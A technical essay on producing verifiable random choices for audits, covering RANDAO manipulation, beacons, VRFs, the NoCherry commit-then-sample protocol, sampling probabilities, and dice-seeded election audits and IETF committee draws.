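If the holder knows which inputs will come up, it can still cheat by generating keys until one gives convenient outputs and then publishing that one. The input therefore has to include something that nobody knew when the holder published its key, such as a beacon value. The holder can also refuse to publish an output.

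### What the last proposers can do to RANDAO

Refusal to publish matters most in RANDAO, the random value that the Ethereum blockchain uses to decide who may add blocks. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long. The participants, called validators, have deposited about $80 billion in total, and one of them may propose a block in each slot. To update the value, the proposer signs the current epoch number and hashes the signature, and the protocol combines the hash with the current RANDAO value using bitwise exclusive-or (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*). The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers of a later one.

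The signature is unique, so a proposer can't try out different contributions, but it can skip its block. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) gives the example of a proposer that holds the last two slots of an epoch. It can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, and can compute all four results before deciding. A proposer with the last *k* slots can choose from 2^*k* results.

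The effect on an audit can be severe. If an honest draw would catch a company with probability 0.9, a company that controls the last two slots can choose among four results and is caught only if all four would catch it, which has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With the last five slots, the probability falls to 0.9³², or about 0.03. In Alpturer and colleagues' model, a validator group with 10% of the stake gets each slot with probability 10%, so it holds the last two slots in 1% of epochs. Proposers know their slots in advance, so a company that may choose when its audit takes place can wait for such an epoch.

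An attacker doesn't have to own any validators to influence the random number. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* (2025) presents PayToBias, a program on the blockchain through which the proposer of the last slots can sell its influence over the number. The proposer reveals its contributions in advance so that buyers can compute the possible results and pay for the one they want. The program then checks the block headers to see which slots the proposer skipped, and releases the money.

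A proposer who manipulates the random number by skipping blocks loses the rewards from those blocks. Alpturer and colleagues find that manipulation becomes more attractive when part of a skipped reward passes to the next block, or when several blocks in a row are worth more than the same number of separate blocks. Longer epochs reduce the gain, and suitable penalties for skipping blocks near the end of an epoch can make honesty the best strategy. But these penalties are based on what a proposer can earn on Ethereum, and a company that stands to lose a large contract over a failed audit might be willing to pay them.

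Another proposed remedy is a verifiable delay function, which takes a fixed time to compute even on very fast hardware. If the delay is long enough, the last proposer has to decide before the result is available. Ferreira and colleagues list the function as part of RANDAO, but the mechanism Alpturer and colleagues describe does not include it.

### Evidence that is fixed, attacks that are not

A beacon works well when the evidence is fixed before the random value appears, as in the *OVIG* audits of model training. It then doesn't matter that everybody learns at the same moment which records the auditors will inspect.

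The 5% check is different because requests keep arriving after the draw, and attackers could compute the day's choices from a single public value. The company could use a new beacon value for each request, taken from a round after the request arrived. With a three-second beacon, this is practical for reviews done after the user has the answer. If the check had to finish before the answer went out, every user would have to wait for the beacon, even those whose requests the company doesn't select. Attackers would also learn immediately which of their requests the company selected, and could abandon an account before the reviewer got to it.

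Some choices also have to be made before an attack starts. A company might, for example, decide at random which of several filters to run today, or where to place decoy files that reveal an intruder. If the placement depended on a public random value, the intruder could work out which files to avoid.

### Adding a secret

For these cases the company needs a random value that it can't choose and outsiders can't compute. The six steps of the 5% check get one by combining a secret with a public draw. If the draw comes from a beacon, the company commits to a random 32-byte secret *s* and names the future round that it will use. Once the beacon has published that round's value *b*, the company computes the key

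*k* = H(tag, *s*, *b*),

with a different tag from the one in the commitment.

SatoshiDice, a Bitcoin betting site that opened in April 2012, used an early and incomplete version of this. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the site hashed each bet's transaction hash together with a secret on its server, and the first four bytes of the result decided the bet. The public value came from the bettor's transaction, so anyone who knew the secret, such as the site's staff, could have prepared transactions until one won. A beacon value that arrives after the commitment, and that neither side can influence, prevents this.

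To see why the company can't steer *k*, assume that some fraction *g* of all possible keys would suit it. An insider might want a key that leaves 100 planned requests unchecked, for instance. At a 5% rate, *g* is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Suppose the insider computes *q* hashes before the beacon value appears. Treat H as a random oracle and *b* as a uniformly random 256-bit value. The chance that the insider has already computed H(tag, *s*, *b*) for the value that comes up is at most *q*/2²⁵⁶. If they haven't, *k* is a fresh random value, and it suits them with probability *g*. So

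Pr[*k* suits the company] ≤ *g* + *q*/2²⁵⁶.

Even if the insider computes 2⁸⁰ hashes, far more than an ordinary company could compute in a day, the second term is only 2⁻¹⁷⁶, so the preparation gains them practically nothing. But if they knew *b* before committing, they could try about 170 values of *s* and expect to find a suitable key.

Outsiders, by contrast, see *b* but don't know *s*. They could guess *s*, compute the key, and compare the resulting predictions with a few checks they have noticed. But a random 32-byte secret is as hard to guess as a salt of that length.

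The argument needs more from H than collision resistance. A function that puts a zero in front of every SHA-256 digest is as collision-resistant as SHA-256, but the first bit of every key would be 0. Treating H as a random oracle is convenient but assumes more than necessary. If the commitment is secure, it is enough that H acts as a pseudorandom function both with *s* as the key and *b* as the input, which protects against outsiders, and with *b* as the key and *s* as the input, which protects against the company. Cryptographers call such a function a dual pseudorandom function. The second condition resembles what Karamuk and colleagues assume about their publicly known key.

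Felten's airport scheme adds its two numbers instead of hashing them. If the addition wraps around at a fixed maximum, the sum is exactly uniform whenever the public number is uniform and independent of the secret, without any assumption about a hash. But the sum gives less protection if a key leaks. If the agency used the same secret on two days, the two keys would differ by the same amount as the two public numbers, so anyone who learned one key could compute the other. With the hash, a leaked key doesn't reveal *s*.

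### Refusals and leaks

The company sees *k* before it has to open anything, so it is again the last revealer. It can use the key for a day, find that an honest opening would expose a missed check, and claim to have lost *s*. If the rules count a missing opening as a failed audit, the company has to keep backups of *s*, because a real loss will look the same as a false claim.

drand's signatures make a partial remedy possible, known as timelock encryption. The company encrypts *s* and the salt in such a way that the signature from a later round will decrypt them, and publishes the result along with its commitment. Once that round arrives, anyone can open the commitment without the company's cooperation. The company could still have encrypted nonsense, unless it also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it didn't. And a group of corrupt nodes large enough to reach the threshold could read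 the secret early.

A leak of *s* is harder to notice than a refusal, because the opening at the end of the day will still be valid. Anyone who has *s* can compute every choice as soon as *b* is public. Using a new secret every hour limits how many choices one leak reveals. Keeping *s* inside a hardware module that computes choices but never releases the secret makes it harder to copy, although someone with access to the module could still use it to compute the choices for requests they plan to send.

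### Proving a single decision

Opening *s* exposes all the day's choices at once. If a customer asks at noon whether the company should have checked a particular request, the company can't prove the answer without also revealing which requests it will check that afternoon.

With a VRF, the company can let a customer confirm the decision on one request without letting them predict any other. It publishes a VRF key before the beacon round, then applies the VRF to *b* together with each request's identifier. It checks the request if the output falls in the lowest 5% of the range. At noon it gives the customer the output and proof for that one request. Because *b* is part of every input, the company couldn't have picked its VRF key to suit particular requests. It can keep the same key for months and take a new beacon value each day.

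The hash construction is simpler and needs much less computation per request because it uses no elliptic-curve arithmetic. It also lets outsiders recompute all the decisions, whereas a VRF proof lets them check only the decision it covers. A company has little reason to use a VRF if it can wait until the end of the day, but it probably should use one if it has to answer individual complaints while the secret is still in use.

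### What recent cryptanalysis affects

The usual VRFs, drand and RANDAO all use elliptic curves, and their security depends on the difficulty of discrete logarithms or closely related problems, which a large quantum computer could solve. The protection of the secret *s* in *k* = H(tag, *s*, *b*) depends only on a hash function, which does not rely on those problems.

This difference became more important during 2026, as AI models began to find new attacks. In July, Anthropic published an attack on the signature scheme HAWK and an improved attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES, both found by its model Claude Mythos (*Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, 2026). Neither breaks any of the sources of randomness described here. The October discovery about the curve seeds was not an attack on the curves either.

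The December disclosures are harder to assess. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that on 2 December three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes them as saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that the post-quantum standards rest on different principles. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. Their description of the weaknesses suggests that the problem lies in older public-key cryptography, which includes elliptic curves, but the public evidence doesn't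 show whether any particular curve is affected.

If somebody learned to compute secret keys from public ones on these curves, a VRF would lose its secrecy, and attackers could predict which requests the company would check. drand's future values would become predictable but not changeable, because each round would still have only one valid signature. In the secret-plus-beacon construction, outsiders still wouldn't know *s*. Only the company could exploit the predictability, by computing *b* before committing. A defender who mainly fears outside attackers therefore has good reason to prefer this hash construction for now.

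| Source | Who can predict or influence it | Cryptographic basis | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's own committed seed | The defender, who chooses it freely | Hash function | Keeping choices secret from outsiders |
| Two-party coin flip | Whoever opens last can quit | Commitments | Draws where quitting counts as losing |
| drand | A threshold of nodes can predict it but not change it | BLS signatures on elliptic curves, hash function | Inspecting evidence that is already fixed |
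| NIST beacon | The operator can predict or choose it | Digital signatures, hash function | Fixed evidence, combined with a later drand value |
| VRF | The key holder can predict it, and can withhold it | Usually elliptic curves, hash function | Proving single decisions |
| RANDAO | The last *k* proposers can choose among 2^*k* values | BLS signatures on elliptic curves, hash function | Draws with little money at stake |
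| Secret plus beacon | The defender can predict it once *b* is public, and can refuse to open | Hash function, plus whatever the beacon needs | Choices that must stay secret during an attack |

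## Turning a random number into a decision that can be checked

The company derives one 32-byte key for the day from its secret and the beacon value. From this key it has to compute about a million separate answers, "check" or "skip", and a stranger with different software must be able to compute the same answers later. The public random value must therefore come with a precise specification of the deterministic steps that follow, as Brandão noted in *Randomness Beacon Applications* (2021), a NIST poster.

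According to NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, an early draft of the protocol, the random functions built into programming languages are unsuitable because JavaScript and Python use different generators, so the same seed gives different results in each. The draft instead builds every random choice from HMAC-SHA256, which all common cryptographic libraries provide.

### A threshold for each request

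The 5% check decides on each request separately. In exact terms, the company computes

*v* = the first 64 bits of HMAC-SHA256(key, tag, request number)

and reads *v* as a whole number between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. It checks the request if *v* is below 5% of 2⁶⁴, rounded down, which is 922,337,203,685,477,580. The rounding changes the probability by less than 2⁻⁶⁴. Each request has a 5% chance of a check, whatever happened to the others.

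Two programs that follow the scheme correctly should never disagree about a decision, so the details have to be exact. In one of the draft's test cases, the HMAC output begins with the bytes b4 and 23 (in hexadecimal). The draft reads the first eight bytes in reverse order and gets a number 8.5% of the way up the range, so at a 10% rate it selects the item. In the order that Karamuk and colleagues use in the published version, the same bytes give a number 70% of the way up, and the item would not be selected. The draft's threshold for 10% is also too high by 103, because the computer stored 0.10 as a binary fraction. This would change a decision only about once in 180 quadrillion items, but the published version avoids the error by stating the rate in parts per million and calculating only with whole numbers.

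With a threshold, the number of checks varies from day to day. A million requests lead to 50,000 checks on average, with a standard deviation of about 218, so the total will usually be between 49,500 and 50,500. But the company can decide on each request as it arrives. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) recommends independent selection for postal ballots because officials can choose ballots as they come in, put them aside, and inspect them after election day.

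The rule also allows different rates for different requests. A reader of the Princeton CITP blog pointed out that passengers on an airport's secret "always search" list could discover they were on it within a few trips. An ordinary passenger would be searched on three trips in a row only once in 8,000 times. Felten replied that searching people on the list less than 100% of the time would make the list harder to detect, but would also mean missing some of them. An AI company could likewise check 80% of the requests that trigger its secret warning rule by using a higher threshold for them.

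Request numbers have to be assigned carefully. Another reader noted that if the airport's rule used only names, an attacker could send one John Smith through the checkpoint to see whether he was searched, and then send a second John Smith with a bomb. Felten agreed that the identifier has to be unique and outside the user's control. The company shouldn't control it either, because it could give a selected request a new number, which would have a 95% chance of not being selected. If the number goes up by one with each request and users receive it with their answers, both sides have little room for manipulation.

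### A sample of fixed size

If the list is complete before the draw, an auditor may prefer a sample of exactly *m* items, which a partial Fisher–Yates shuffle can produce. The program picks a random position from the whole list and swaps the item there into first place. It then picks from the remaining positions and swaps the item there into second place, and so on until the first *m* places hold the sample.

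NoCherry's draft gives an example with five items and a rate of 40%, so *m* is 2. The first pseudorandom number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the program swaps the first item with the one four places further on, the fifth. The second number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the program swaps the second item with the one three places further on. This is again the fifth position, which now holds the original first item. The sample consists of the original fifth and first items.

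Taking remainders can make some positions more likely than others, which is called modulo bias. Suppose a program uses a single random byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose among 100 items. The remainders 0 to 55 each come from three values and the remainders 56 to 99 from only two, so each of the first 56 items is 50% more likely to be chosen than each of the rest. Rejection sampling removes this bias by discarding any value of 200 or more and drawing again, which leaves two values for each item.

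The statistics language R has had a similar problem. Ottoboni and Stark (2018), in *Random problems with R*, found that it chose list positions by multiplying a random fraction by the length of the list and rounding down. For lists of just under 2³¹ items, some items could be almost twice as likely to be chosen as others, although for a million items the difference was at most about 0.04%. They recommended drawing just enough random bits to number every item in the list and discarding numbers past the end.

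NoCherry's draft took remainders, while the published version uses rejection sampling. With 64-bit numbers and 100,000 items, the bias from remainders was smaller than one part in 100 trillion, so the change made no practical difference. But it simplifies the security argument, because the sample is exactly uniform if the underlying numbers are.

Those numbers can only be pseudorandom, however. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 items from 1,000, but a 32-byte seed has only 2²⁵⁶ values, so most samples can never occur. If HMAC is a good pseudorandom function, though, no feasible computation can distinguish the result from a truly uniform sample.

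Another way to select a fixed number of items is to give each one a pseudorandom ticket number, computed from the seed and the item's name, and take the *m* smallest. *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) calls such sampling consistent. As with the shuffle, an auditor who finds a problem in the first 100 items can continue to 200 without losing any work. Removing an item doesn't change the order of the others, whereas in the shuffle it can.

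| Rule | Number selected | Needs the complete list first | Effect of removing one item, with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Varies around the chosen rate | No | None on the other items |
| Shuffle | Exact | Yes | Can change the whole sample |
| Ticket numbers | Exact | Yes | If the item was in the sample, the next one replaces it |

### What has to be inside the commitment

Everything that affects the answer, including the rate, has to be fixed before the random value exists. Suppose a day's traffic contains fifty embarrassing requests, and the company may announce its rate after computing every value of *v*. The lowest of fifty random values lies on average about 2% of the way up the range, so the company could claim a policy of checking, say, 1.9% of requests and present a clean sample that passes every recalculation.

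The order of the list matters for the shuffle because the random numbers select positions in it. A company that could rearrange its list after the draw could move the bad items to positions that the shuffle had not selected. If it could choose between the threshold and the shuffle, it could make both draws and show the one with the better result. In NoCherry's draft, the server chose the method by the length of the list, with a cut-off that each operator could change. In the published version, the data holder signs the choice as part of the commitment, and a receipt that uses the other method fails verification.

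*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) gives similar advice for drawing committee members from a pool of volunteers. Organisers should publish the numbered list, the exact algorithm and the future sources of randomness in advance. Lottery results, for example, sometimes appear in the order of the draw and sometimes in numerical order, so the algorithm sorts them first to keep the format from affecting the selection.

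Eastlake also warns against correcting the list after publication, because adding or deleting one name can change every selection. If someone's eligibility is in doubt, the organisers should leave the name in and skip it if it is drawn and the person turns out to be ineligible. Skipping is riskier in an audit, where a company could declare an item ineligible because the draw selected it. The commitment should therefore also include the grounds for exclusion, in a form that outsiders can apply.

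For the 5% check, the company can't commit to a list of requests in advance because the day's requests haven't arrived yet. It has to use the counter instead, so it must publish its numbering scheme along with the rule, the rate and the beacon round.

### NoCherry, step by step

NoCherry combines these elements for a dataset that is complete before the draw. Karamuk and colleagues' main example is an AI benchmark whose maintainer keeps the test questions secret, to keep them out of training data, but wants to convince outsiders that the questions are sound.

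The maintainer hashes each question, adds a fresh salt and hashes again. The commitment is a signed file containing the list of salted hashes, the number of items, the rate, the selection method and the number of the current drand round, which is the anchor. The maintainer sends this file to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records when the file arrives, using its own clock, but never receives the questions.

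The second beacon round after the anchor decides the sample. Suppose the maintainer signs during round 1,000. Rounds are three seconds apart, so round 1,002 starts six seconds after round 1,000. A server refuses any commitment that arrives less than one second before round 1,002, in case its clock is slightly slow. The maintainer therefore has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers, depending on when in the round they signed. If round 1,001 decided the sample, someone who signed late in round 1,000 would have no time to do this.

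Once round 1,002 is out, each server computes the selection and signs a receipt containing the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items. The maintainer then publishes the selected questions with their openings. NoCherry includes the hash of the whole commitment in the draw, so changing the list or the rate produces an unrelated selection. The draft's shuffle used only the beacon value, so it would have picked the same positions in every list of the same length committed in the same round.

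A verifier with a receipt, the openings and the data can work offline, even after the servers have shut down. The verifier confirms that

1. the commitment is complete, its signature is valid and its hash is correct;
2. the server's signature on the receipt is valid;
3. the beacon value is genuine for the stated round;
4. that round is two after the anchor, and the recorded arrival time is earlier;
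5. recomputing the draw, with the signed method and rate, gives the same selection;
6. the maintainer's signature on the published openings is valid;
7. the openings fit this commitment, and the maintainer has labelled only drawn items as selected;
8. the published data matches the opened hashes;
9. no selected item is missing.

The computation takes little time. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items takes 200 milliseconds, and signing takes another 85 milliseconds. Checking a receipt takes 119 milliseconds for a sample of fixed size and 239 milliseconds for the threshold rule. Hashing the underlying files takes longer, about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes.

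The anchor is needed because the servers don't communicate with each other. If each server simply used the next round after a commitment arrived, one server could receive the commitment before a beacon round and another could receive it after. They could then draw different samples, and the maintainer could show whichever one looked better. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and the live beacon, spreading the arrival times by up to three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers chose different rounds in half the trials at a spread of 1.5 seconds and in all of them at three seconds. The selections also differed in 208 of the 211 trials where the servers chose different rounds.

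With the anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions and never disagreed on the round. The acceptance rate was low partly because two thirds of the trials deliberately added a delay of one to six seconds. Among submissions without that delay, acceptance depended on how recent the anchor was. Public relays often lag behind the beacon, and when the maintainer's program used the latest round reported by a relay, the servers accepted only 70% of submissions. When the program also checked its own clock and used the later of the two rounds, they accepted 97%.

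All three servers ran on a local testbed, so the experiment gives little evidence about delays and clock errors between distant organisations. Karamuk and colleagues sketch arguments for the security guarantees but do not prove them in full, and they have not yet reported results from a real deployment.

### How likely the sample is to catch something

Suppose *d* of the committed items are bad. With the threshold rule at rate *p*, each bad item escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so the sample contains at least one of them with probability

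1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

If the auditor draws exactly *m* of *n* items, the probability is

1 − C(*n* − *d*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good items.

| Check rate (threshold rule) | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
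| 5% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | over 0.99 |

If each item has a 10% chance of being checked, a reviewer is almost certain to catch at least one of fifty bad items, but will miss a single bad item nine times out of ten. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread manipulation but poor at finding one catastrophic request. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad item, the dataset must contain 29 of them at a 10% checking rate, or 59 at a 5% rate.

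The size of the dataset hardly matters if the sampling rate stays the same. With ten bad items and a 10% sample, the probability of finding at least one bad item is 0.653 for 1,000 items and 0.651 for 10,000. The two rules also give nearly the same results unless a large share of a small dataset is bad. If half of 100 items are bad and the rate is 1%, drawing exactly one item finds a bad one with probability 0.50. The threshold rule finds one with probability only 0.39, mainly because it selects nothing 37% of the time.

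*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies (PCAOB), gives an example of what an auditor can conclude from a sample with no deviations from a company's rules. The auditor is prepared to accept a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of the true rate being higher than 5% is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of finding no deviations in 60 items would be only 0.046.

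These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad item in the sample. A higher sampling rate catches more bad items but also exposes more of a private dataset. Ten independent audits that each sample 10% of a benchmark will make about 65% of its questions public.

### Redrawing and the name rule

Redrawing is the greatest threat to these probabilities. The maintainer can create five commitments to the same data by changing the salts or the order of the items, register them all with the same anchor, and publish only the receipt with the selection that suits them best. Each commitment has its own hash, so each leads to a separate draw. If one draw catches the maintainer with probability *P*, five draws raise the chance of escape from 1 − *P* to 1 − *P*⁵.

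Suppose a defender checks a random 10% of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. Five hidden attempts at the draw would raise the chance that every bad item escapes from 0.35 to 0.88. With fifty bad items, the chance would rise from 0.0045 to 0.022, which is still small. With a single bad item, the sanction needed for deterrence would rise from 9 to 99,999 times the gain.

Better randomness does not stop a client from drawing several results and keeping the best one. In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) object that anyone who colludes with the holder of a VRF key can try out inputs in advance. They propose a source that gives a fresh result every time. The hash of the newest block on a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits, and a provider has to run them on a quantum computer and post the results before an ordinary computer could simulate them.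 A client could still run this protocol several times in parallel, so under their rule the verifier takes the first result posted after a time the verifier has specified.

NoCherry addresses this with the name rule, under which each server may register only one commitment per name. A name consists of the data holder's public key, a title for the series of audits and a number, such as the seventh audit of a particular benchmark. The verifier chooses the name and a set of servers in advance, and requires a receipt for the same commitment from each server. If at least one of these servers is honest, it signs only one commitment under that name, so no second commitment can collect all the receipts, even if all the other servers help the data holder.

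Under the draft's weaker rule, a commitment was valid if any one server had recorded it. This made registration more reliable, but a single corrupt server could break the guarantee.

### Abandoned draws

The name rule leaves a loophole if the verifier learns about registrations only from the data holder. The beacon value is public, so the maintainer knows the selection as soon as the round comes out. If the selection looks bad, they can discard the receipts, say that a server failed to respond, and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable because, even with fresh anchors, 14 of 140 trials did not get a receipt from all three servers, although this happened only at the largest artificial delays.

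The verifier should therefore ask the servers directly after the selection round. If any server holds a commitment under the agreed name with the maintainer's signature, the audit must use that commitment, and the maintainer fails if they can't supply all its receipts and openings. The maintainer also fails if the servers hold two different signed commitments under that name. The maintainer may use a new name only if every server answers and none has the old one on its list. A corrupt server can't frame the maintainer by inventing an entry, because it can't forge the signature.

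This means an honest maintainer fails the audit if one server is down at the wrong moment. Choosing a later round for the draw would give submissions more time to arrive. The verifier also has to query the servers while they still have the commitment, which they may keep for only a limited time. The default in NoCherry's draft was a month.

### Backdating and new identities

A corrupt server can also accept a commitment after the beacon value is published and record an earlier arrival time. The maintainer could then try thousands of versions, pick one with a convenient sample and have it backdated. The beacon round does not limit backdating, because the schedule of rounds is public and a server can write any time next to an old round number. The draft wrongly put the limit at about three seconds. In the published version, Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can detect backdating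 from a single receipt.

They again rely on the required servers for protection, because all of them would have to falsify the time to defeat it. They admit that this comes close to assuming what the protocol is supposed to prove. An outside timestamping service could provide separate evidence that the commitment existed before the draw, but they leave this to future work.

The name rule also doesn't stop a maintainer from using several keys, since anyone can create a new key for free and each new key makes a new name. Servers can publish lists of the names registered under each key, which would expose extra attempts with the same key if the lists are complete and somebody reads them. The only remedy for extra keys is to know who is behind each one. In the planned deployment, a shared benchmark for video models, each institution takes part by invitation and has one accountable identity. A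 public website where anyone could register would not have this protection.

### Missing openings

Under NoCherry, an audit fails if any selected item lacks a valid opening. Under a more lenient rule, a data holder could hide bad items by claiming to have lost them. If 10 of 1,000 questions are bad, a sample of 100 contains one bad question on average, and losing one file in a hundred looks like carelessness.

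The strict rule has a precedent in accounting. When auditors test whether a company follows its controls, the PCAOB ordinarily requires them to count a selected item they can't examine as a deviation. When they test amounts of money, they have more discretion, and may look for other evidence if the missing item could change their conclusion. The Australian standard from the AUASB is stricter. In both kinds of test, if the auditor can't test an item by any suitable procedure, it counts as a deviation or misstatement. The standard does allow a replacement when the planned test doesn't apply to the selected item. In a commit-then-sample audit, the replacement should come from the same random order, so that nobody can choose it.

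### Items that nobody committed

A draw can select only items that are on the list. A benchmark maintainer could leave flawed questions out of the commitment, or an AI company could leave harmful requests out of its record, and every signature, opening and recalculation would still be correct. Karamuk and colleagues therefore promise only that the sample is drawn fairly from the committed items, and leave it to others to establish that the list is complete.

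Auditors deal with this by sampling from a different source. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that has shipped goods without recording the sales. Sampling the recorded sales will never find the missing ones, so the auditor can start from the shipping documents and look for the sale that matches each shipment. An auditor of an AI company could similarly draw requests from billing records or network logs and look for them in the committed record. These sources also belong to the company, but to hide a request it would have to falsify all of them consistently.

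Users can help, because each knows their own request's number and can ask for the matching entry. If users check one request in a hundred and the company has left out fifty entries, the probability that somebody notices is about 0.39. It is likely to be lower for the requests that matter most, since people who have sent harmful requests have no reason to complain that the company didn't record them.

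For the benchmark, a verifier can require the maintainer to calculate every published score from exactly the committed questions. Leaving flawed questions out of the commitment would then remove them from the benchmark too. The maintainer could also add thousands of harmless questions. If the audit samples a fixed fraction of the questions, each flawed question is still just as likely to be selected. But if the audit always draws 100 questions, expanding the benchmark from 1,000 to 10,000 questions reduces the chance of catching at least one of ten flawed questions from 0.65 to about 0.10.

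## Use in elections, lotteries and cryptographic protocols

Election officials were using commit-then-sample before anyone applied it to AI systems. They commit to a record of the election, roll dice to choose which paper ballots to inspect, and then compare those ballots with the machine count.

### Election audits

In a risk-limiting audit, people read a random sample of the paper ballots. If the sample supports the announced result strongly enough, the audit stops. Otherwise they read more ballots, up to a full hand count, which replaces the machine result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the announced outcome is wrong.

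Officials first need a ballot manifest, which lists the stored batches and the number of ballots in each. If three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, the random number 254 refers to the 24th ballot in the second batch. Officials therefore have to fix the manifest and the order of the ballots before the draw.

The most efficient audits compare each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of the same ballot. At a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop after 4.8/*m* ballots if it finds no discrepancies, where *m* is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. With a lead of 500 votes among 10,000 ballots, *m* is 0.05 and the sample is 96 ballots. To produce a false lead of that size, the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, because moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the lead by two. A random sample of 96 misses all 250 with probability 0.975⁹⁶,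 or about 0.09. If the sample contains one such ballot, the audit needs another 140 ballots before it can stop.

Merced County in California audited its November 2011 election this way. A separate program had read images of all 7,120 ballots, and the auditors posted its readings online before the draw so anyone could check that they didn't change. Each of the four people present then contributed two digits to the seed for the draw. All 198 sampled ballots matched the posted readings.

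Colorado regulates the order of these steps. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires most counties to upload their manifest and the machine's record of every ballot, with a hash of each file, by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits, and a generator based on SHA-256 turns the seed into a list of ballots. A county that knew the list before uploading its files could correct its record of those ballots and leave the others wrong. The state must also announce the risk limit 32 days before the election and choose the contests to audit by the Friday after it.

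Counties later remove any votes that could identify a voter from the record. The shortened file no longer matches the original hash, so outsiders can't use it to check the remaining votes. With a Merkle root instead, a county could withhold a few entries and still let outsiders check the rest.

The Colorado Department of State (2025) reports that its audits, which began in 2017, have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system not working as intended. The state set a risk limit of 3% in 2025, so a wrong outcome in an audited contest would have had at least a 97% chance of leading to a full hand count. But that figure holds only if the paper ballots are intact. A hash protects the electronic record, while only seals and custody logs protect the paper. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

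### Dice, envelopes and the last roll

In 2006, Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed using dice to pick each precinct or ballot directly, since observers can watch the rolls. Cordero noted that some officials were wary of dice because people associate them with gambling. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, raises the more serious objection that watching a roll doesn't show that the die is fair. An insider who can make one die never land below five can change the votes in every precinct whose number contains only digits below five, because those precincts will never be picked.

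Dice would supply only the seed. Each participant rolls five dice ten times at home, seals the 50 digits in an envelope and puts it in a transparent locked box. Officials open the envelopes in public and combine all the digits into one seed. The envelopes work as commitments because nobody can change their digits after seeing anyone else's. Participants also can't withhold their digits at that stage, since the officials already have the envelopes. If the officials combine the digits properly, one honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable.

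Recent audits use a simpler procedure. In May 2026, 20 people in Georgia each rolled one digit in public (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). In November, ten state employees took turns rolling 20 digits for Pennsylvania's audit (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*). Someone who could control the last die would already know the other 19 digits and could choose among ten samples, which the sealed envelopes prevent.

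Short seeds also help an attacker, as Rescorla (2009) points out in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*. With a four-digit seed there are only 10,000 possible samples, so the attacker can compute them all in advance and change votes in the places that appear in the fewest samples.

Texas held its first statewide audit under its 2021 laws that November and rolled the dice on a livestream, as described in Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). The audit's seed had ten digits, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026). That gives ten billion possible seeds, which leaves an attacker little to gain. The winner led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, so the 4.8/*m* rule would require only about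 40 ballots.

### A committee chosen by lottery numbers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, draws the ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from a pool of volunteers. About 100 people volunteered each year when Eastlake wrote RFC 3797, which describes the draw. The procedure needs no cryptographic commitment, because the IETF publishes everything else about the draw before the random numbers are known.

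Eastlake's example has 25 names and three invented sources: a lottery number, the winning horses at a racetrack and six numbers from another lottery. Written out in a fixed format, the results form the string

9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The organisers add a counter to both ends of the string and hash it with MD5, an older hash function. They divide the result by 25 and add one to the remainder, which selects the 17th name on the list. They raise the counter, hash again and divide by 24 to choose among the remaining names. They continue past ten names to get an ordered list of substitutes in case someone declines.

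The sources must be outside the IETF's control, which rules out its own meeting attendance figures, for example. The last source also has to supply much of the randomness. If someone knows all the other results and can choose among ten outcomes of the final one, they can compute all ten committees and raise a friend's chance of selection from 10% to about 65%. Eastlake therefore recommends ending with a government lottery. Share prices have proved a poor choice because trading suspensions, mergers and stock splits can cause disputes over which number to use.

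In 2003, an earlier version of the method was used to choose a technical prefix for internet addresses in non-Latin scripts. The organisation responsible drew the prefix at random so that nobody could register valuable names with it in advance.

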